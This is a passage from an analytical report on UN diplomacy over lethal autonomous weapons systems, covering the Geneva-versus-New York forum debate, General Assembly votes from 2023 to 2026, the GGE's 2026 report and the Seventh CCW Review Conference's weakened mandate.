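States had already disagreed over the choice of forum in their replies to Guterres, which he summarised in paragraphs 51 to 61 of his report. A state's position on a treaty did not determine which forum it preferred. Argentina, for example, had helped to write a draft protocol and considered the CCW the appropriate place for it. But it also acknowledged in its reply that other forums could help with universality and with links to subjects such as cybersecurity and labour.

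Supporters of keeping the talks in Geneva argue above all that the main military powers take part there. Several told Guterres that the GGE included the states with the most advanced capabilities and balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate self-defence. Russia made the same argument in its explanation of vote. The argument has some force, because a treaty without these powers would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. Minor, who favours leaving the CCW, accepts that an effective treaty needs some of them as partners.

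The same powers also sit in the General Assembly, but they lack the veto there that the consensus rule gives them in Geneva. Minor suspects that they opposed a larger Assembly process because it might lead to "outcomes they might dislike but could not veto". Several states replied, in effect, that talks on international security ought to proceed by consensus, and a majority that adopts a treaty cannot make the minority join it. But a consensus rule also blocks restrictions that some military powers would accept. As Minor points out, the CCW's members can renew their discussions indefinitely without agreeing on any restrictions.

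The GGE in Geneva also has expertise. By 2024 it had been bringing together lawyers, soldiers, engineers and diplomats for years, and Russia saw no "added value" in holding similar discussions elsewhere. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN wrote in *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024) that the group was already addressing the full range of concerns "in a comprehensive and inclusive manner". Stop Killer Robots disagreed, complaining that human rights and the ethics of targeting people were still missing from the CCW talks in November 2024.

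The case for New York is stronger on those subjects, because the Assembly can discuss anything within the UN Charter, including police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime. India also objected to this breadth and voted against a paragraph of L.77, arguing that human rights law and international criminal law were outside the First Committee's remit. That position would leave both areas of law to other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, which do not negotiate weapons treaties.

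Some states feared that parallel talks would fragment the work. India said that they duplicated "efforts and resources" and abstained on both paragraphs setting up the consultations. Russia thought they could undermine the GGE's attempts to find consensus. Other states had told Guterres that discussions outside the GGE could be useful, especially if they supported the group. Later events give little support to Russia's fear, since the New York meeting did not stop the GGE from producing a text that 76 states were ready to use as a basis for negotiations.

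The simplest argument for meeting in New York is that the UN has 193 members, while the CCW has 128 parties. Russia replied that the GGE is open to everyone. Non-parties may attend as observers, but they cannot block a decision as a party can, and Russia itself had objected in 2023 to letting observers speak in formal session. Minor notes that Caribbean and Pacific states have taken a strong interest in regulation, though many of them have no mission in Geneva or have not joined the CCW.

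The Geneva process nevertheless kept much of its support. According to a United Nations record of CCW talks in 2024, there was "wide support" for the GGE's central role, although the record reflects the views of delegations that had come to Geneva.

### The meeting of 12–13 May 2025

Ninety-six states took part, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*. That is about half of the UN's membership, and fewer states than belong to the CCW. The open invitation evidently did not remove every obstacle to attending or persuade every government to spend two days on the subject.

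After the opening speeches on 12 May, the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, briefed delegates on the work in Geneva, and a UNODA official presented the Secretary-General's report. Sessions on legal and humanitarian questions followed. The second day covered security, technology, ethics and regional initiatives. Experts opened most of the sessions. They included officials from the UN human rights office and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which have little to do with ordinary arms control.

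Guterres sent a video message, which the UN published as *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*. He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 and said work under way, including in the CCW, "is moving us in the right direction". He also narrowed his 2024 condemnation slightly, limiting it to machines that take lives "without human control".

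Austria, which had brought the question to the General Assembly, called the meeting "an important bridge" between the Assembly and the CCW, and suggested that states might join the convention or attend its talks in Geneva as observers (Austria, 2025).

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the speakers at each session. Just under forty states spoke in their own name. The United States, China, India and Israel spoke only during the discussion of the Geneva process after the GGE chair's briefing. Russia spoke then and once more in the legal session. None of the five spoke on humanitarian consequences, security, technology or ethics.

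Those sessions attracted mainly governments that already supported the process. Ten spoke on ethics, including the Holy See, and seven of them had sponsored the resolution. Fifteen, including Algeria, Egypt, Malawi, Nigeria and Kiribati, spoke on security, the most for any topic on the second day. According to Stop Killer Robots, many states, particularly from the global South, warned that autonomous weapons would spread quickly, including to armed groups. They also warned that the weapons would make it easier to start wars and would worsen asymmetric conflict, in which one side is much better armed than the other. Many also supported the two-tier approach.

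Delegates had come to discuss the arguments in the Secretary-General's report. In it, states had pointed out that human rights law limits the use of force more strictly than humanitarian law does, and worried that autonomous targeting could be arbitrary. Outside armed conflict, for instance, police may kill only as a last resort to protect life, and a weapon that fires at anyone matching a profile could hardly be relied on to meet that standard. Several states had raised the use of such weapons in domestic law enforcement. At a lunchtime event run by Austria and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic presented a new study of these problems.

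The security concerns in the report went beyond proliferation. Autonomous systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than people could intervene, and some states feared that governments would fit such systems with nuclear weapons. States were more sharply divided on ethics. Several governments considered it wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, while several others thought the best answer to ethical concerns was to apply humanitarian law properly. If the second group is right, a separate ethical discussion adds little, which may help explain why the major military powers did not join the one in New York.

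The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs posted written statements from only seven of the governments that spoke: Australia (for a group of states), Austria, Costa Rica, Germany, Iran, Kiribati and Sierra Leone. It posted none from the United States, Russia or India. The clearest public guide to Russian and Indian views of the meeting is therefore their statements from six months earlier, when Russia called parallel talks "counterproductive" and India called them duplication. The US position on record was its 2023 warning.

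Smaller countries made more use of the meeting. Kiribati spoke on humanitarian consequences, security and regional initiatives, and Malawi spoke on security. Both had asked in 2024 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Sierra Leone sent its foreign minister to the opening and hosted a reception that evening with Nigeria and Costa Rica.

The consultations ended with remarks by Adedeji Ebo, a senior UNODA official. The official page has those remarks but no chair's summary, recommendations or agreed text. This suited governments that had wanted the talks to stay informal and left the GGE without a document from the consultations to take into account. Stop Killer Robots asked states to meet in New York again and to prepare a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

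## How states voted, and what became of the treaty call

Austria has brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly every autumn since 2023, and no more than six states have voted against any of them. The table gives the votes as yes–no–abstain. The percentages are yes votes as a share of all states that voted or abstained.

| Year and text | First Committee | Yes share | Plenary | Yes share | Members not voting in plenary |
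|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | 164–5–8 | 93% | 152–4–11 | 91% | 26 |
| 2024 (79/62) | 161–3–13 | 91% | 166–3–15 | 90% | 9 |
| 2025 (80/57) | 156–5–8 | 92% | 164–6–7 | 93% | 16 |
| 2026 (draft L.37) | 163–5–9 | 92% | – | – | – |

The 2026 row covers only the First Committee, which voted on 29 October.

Yes votes in the plenary rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, but 17 more states took part in the second vote, and the yes share fell slightly. The UN General Assembly roll call of 22 December 2023 lists 26 members that did not vote, 22 of them African, Caribbean or Pacific states. Few of these were likely opponents. Sierra Leone had sponsored the resolution, and Fiji and Malawi asked the following year for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The same 2023 text had won 164 votes in committee seven weeks before the plenary vote.

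Attendance also explains most of the dip to 156 in the 2025 committee vote, when eight fewer states took part than the year before. Those numbers had recovered by the plenary vote on 1 December. Support has therefore hardly changed in three years, and has changed much less than the opposition.

### Who changed sides

Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the resolution in the 2023 plenary. China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. In the October 2026 committee vote, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the five votes against, Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). China abstained again, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the Geneva conference that followed.

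Russia opposed the resolutions in both years. It objected that the 2023 draft dealt only with risks, and in 2024 it objected to parallel talks in New York.

India voted against the 2023 resolution but abstained in 2024, although the 2024 text went further. In its explanation of vote, India objected to the resolution's legal scope and to duplicating the GGE's work, which would equally have justified a vote against.

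Several eastern European states also abstained in 2024. This was a loss for Austria, because every eastern European government that voted in the 2023 plenary, except Belarus and Russia, had voted yes. The loss may have been brief, since abstentions fell from fifteen in the 2024 plenary to seven in 2025. At least eight of the fifteen states therefore stopped abstaining, and votes against rose by only three, so most of those eight either voted yes or did not vote.

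The United States changed its position the most, voting yes in 2023 and 2024 but no by 2026. In 2023 it said that it would not support a parallel process that undermined the GGE. That objection cannot explain the change, because the 2026 draft set up nothing in New York. It called on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems", in the forum that Washington had defended. Six days after the vote, the United States submitted a paper in Geneva arguing for a non-binding instrument. The paper was a statement of policy, not an explanation of vote, but it suggests that the US objection had shifted from where states would negotiate to what they might produce.

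Israel abstained in 2023 and told Guterres in 2024 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. A state with that position could more easily tolerate a draft that only requested views than one that called for negotiations.

### Resolution 80/57 and the return to Geneva

The 2025 resolution, as adopted, was the first of the three to mention negotiations in a numbered paragraph. The General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", "with a view to future negotiations". It set no date and did not say whether the instrument should be binding.

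The sponsors retreated in other respects. The Assembly ordered no new consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". It dropped the reference to international criminal law that it had added a year earlier and that India had opposed. It noted Guterres's calls to "commence" treaty negotiations, whereas in 2024 it had noted his calls to "urgently conclude" them. It also recalled his remark, in a video message to the New York consultations, that the work under the CCW was moving in the right direction.

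Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this "a modest approach", meant to support the GGE without prejudging its outcome, and found it "extremely disappointing". There was a case for modesty, since the GGE's mandate had a year left and a growing group of states wanted to turn its draft into a treaty text. According to Automated Decision Research, Brazil had read a statement at the September 2025 session for 42 countries that considered the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations". But the sponsors gave up their New York meeting without getting a commitment from Geneva in return, leaving the Assembly with only an agenda item to fall back on if the CCW failed in 2026.

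The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 made little progress. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegates skipped the general debate and scheduled two more GGE sessions for 2026, followed by the Review Conference from 16 to 20 November.

### The text agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. It had produced the "set of elements of an instrument" that its mandate required, including an agreed description of the weapons. Under that description, a lethal autonomous weapons system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together", and it can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by the person operating it. The report excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific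 target and the moment of attack, so an ordinary guided missile fired at a chosen building is outside the category.

The description keeps the word "lethal" but ties it to what a system can do, which settles the dispute over the word much as Pakistan had proposed in 2024.

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari questions the phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated" in the draft definition. The old wording limited a system to the parts that the weapon needed in order to work. It would have excluded a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The GGE's chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, because modern forces link many sensors, computers and weapons in networks, and the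 parts involved may differ from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could make a shared sensor or a data-analysis program part of a weapon system, and states might then have to review its legality. A government that wanted to keep its targeting software out of such reviews would have reason to reopen the definition in any later negotiation.

The elements also include duties. States should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, and make it possible to deactivate a weapon where feasible. They should limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily. These measures are more detailed than the eleven principles of 2019, and Russia and the United States both accepted them.

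Little in the report would prohibit weapons that are not already illegal. The ICRC noted in a paper for the Review Conference, summarised by 日本時事新聞, that the group had not agreed on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had fallen back on general principles of humanitarian law. The final text omits a widely supported ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, as well as a ban on those that target people. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), though it thought the text "left the door open" for a decision in November.

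### The Seventh Review Conference

There were three proposals for the GGE's next mandate before the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a new protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) noted in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven had listed no specific prohibitions and would have built on the September elements. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed a slower version with a draft protocol due in 2028.

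The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding document. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also wrote that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

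| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six others | A protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | A protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided nature | 2028 | 10 a year |

European governments mostly voiced support for negotiations in the weeks before the conference. Norway asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with present threats.

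Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the opening Monday, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. A clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

Løvold has described how the text was then weakened. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon delegates looked at a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework. Overnight it became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the proposal on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and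 restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and some of this account comes from unnamed delegates, but other sources support its central point. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to Russian opposition and listed the United States and Israel among those against binding rules.

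The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Under the mandate it adopted, the GGE will draw up an instrument "without prejudging its nature", the wording used in 2023. The instrument is to specify how humanitarian law applies to the weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether that law needs further development. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

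This is some progress on the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. The group must now write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. Thöni said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, though the parties had removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" a few hours earlier. But the group must agree on its recommendation by consensus, and the 2028 meeting will also decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol at either point.

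Reactions depended on what people compared the outcome with. The Swiss foreign ministry, in a statement reposted by Ziegler, welcomed "a significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also saw an achievement but acknowledged that one could call the glass half empty. It also quoted Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, who called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

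States clearly failed to meet Guterres's target of a binding instrument by 2026. ABC News described 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, a much easier target, but states missed that too. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

### Why 163 votes were not 163 votes for a treaty

Three weeks before the Geneva conference closed, 163 states voted for negotiations. The draft they supported called for "an instrument", which could be a protocol or voluntary guidelines, so a government that opposed new law could vote for the draft without contradicting itself.

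In 2022, six governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, jointly called talk of a treaty premature. All six voted for resolution 78/241 the following year, but the vote did not commit them to a treaty.

A better measure comes from the Review Conference. Halfway through, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count that apparently included some governments that were only open to one. Wire reports also put the number at around 100. That is 65 fewer than the vote in New York.

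Not all of the 65 opposed a treaty. More than sixty UN members are outside the CCW and had less opportunity to state a position at its conference, and Fiji had already referred to 109 supporters in 2024. The number of governments that want binding rules is therefore probably somewhat above 98 and well below 163. Governments can also support a protocol more easily than they can join one. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the convention itself.

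The supporters may still have enough votes for a conference that Russia could not block. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, one more than the majority needed under Article 8. But those states had said they were ready for talks that the main military powers would attend, and some may not want a protocol that Russia and the United States would refuse to join.
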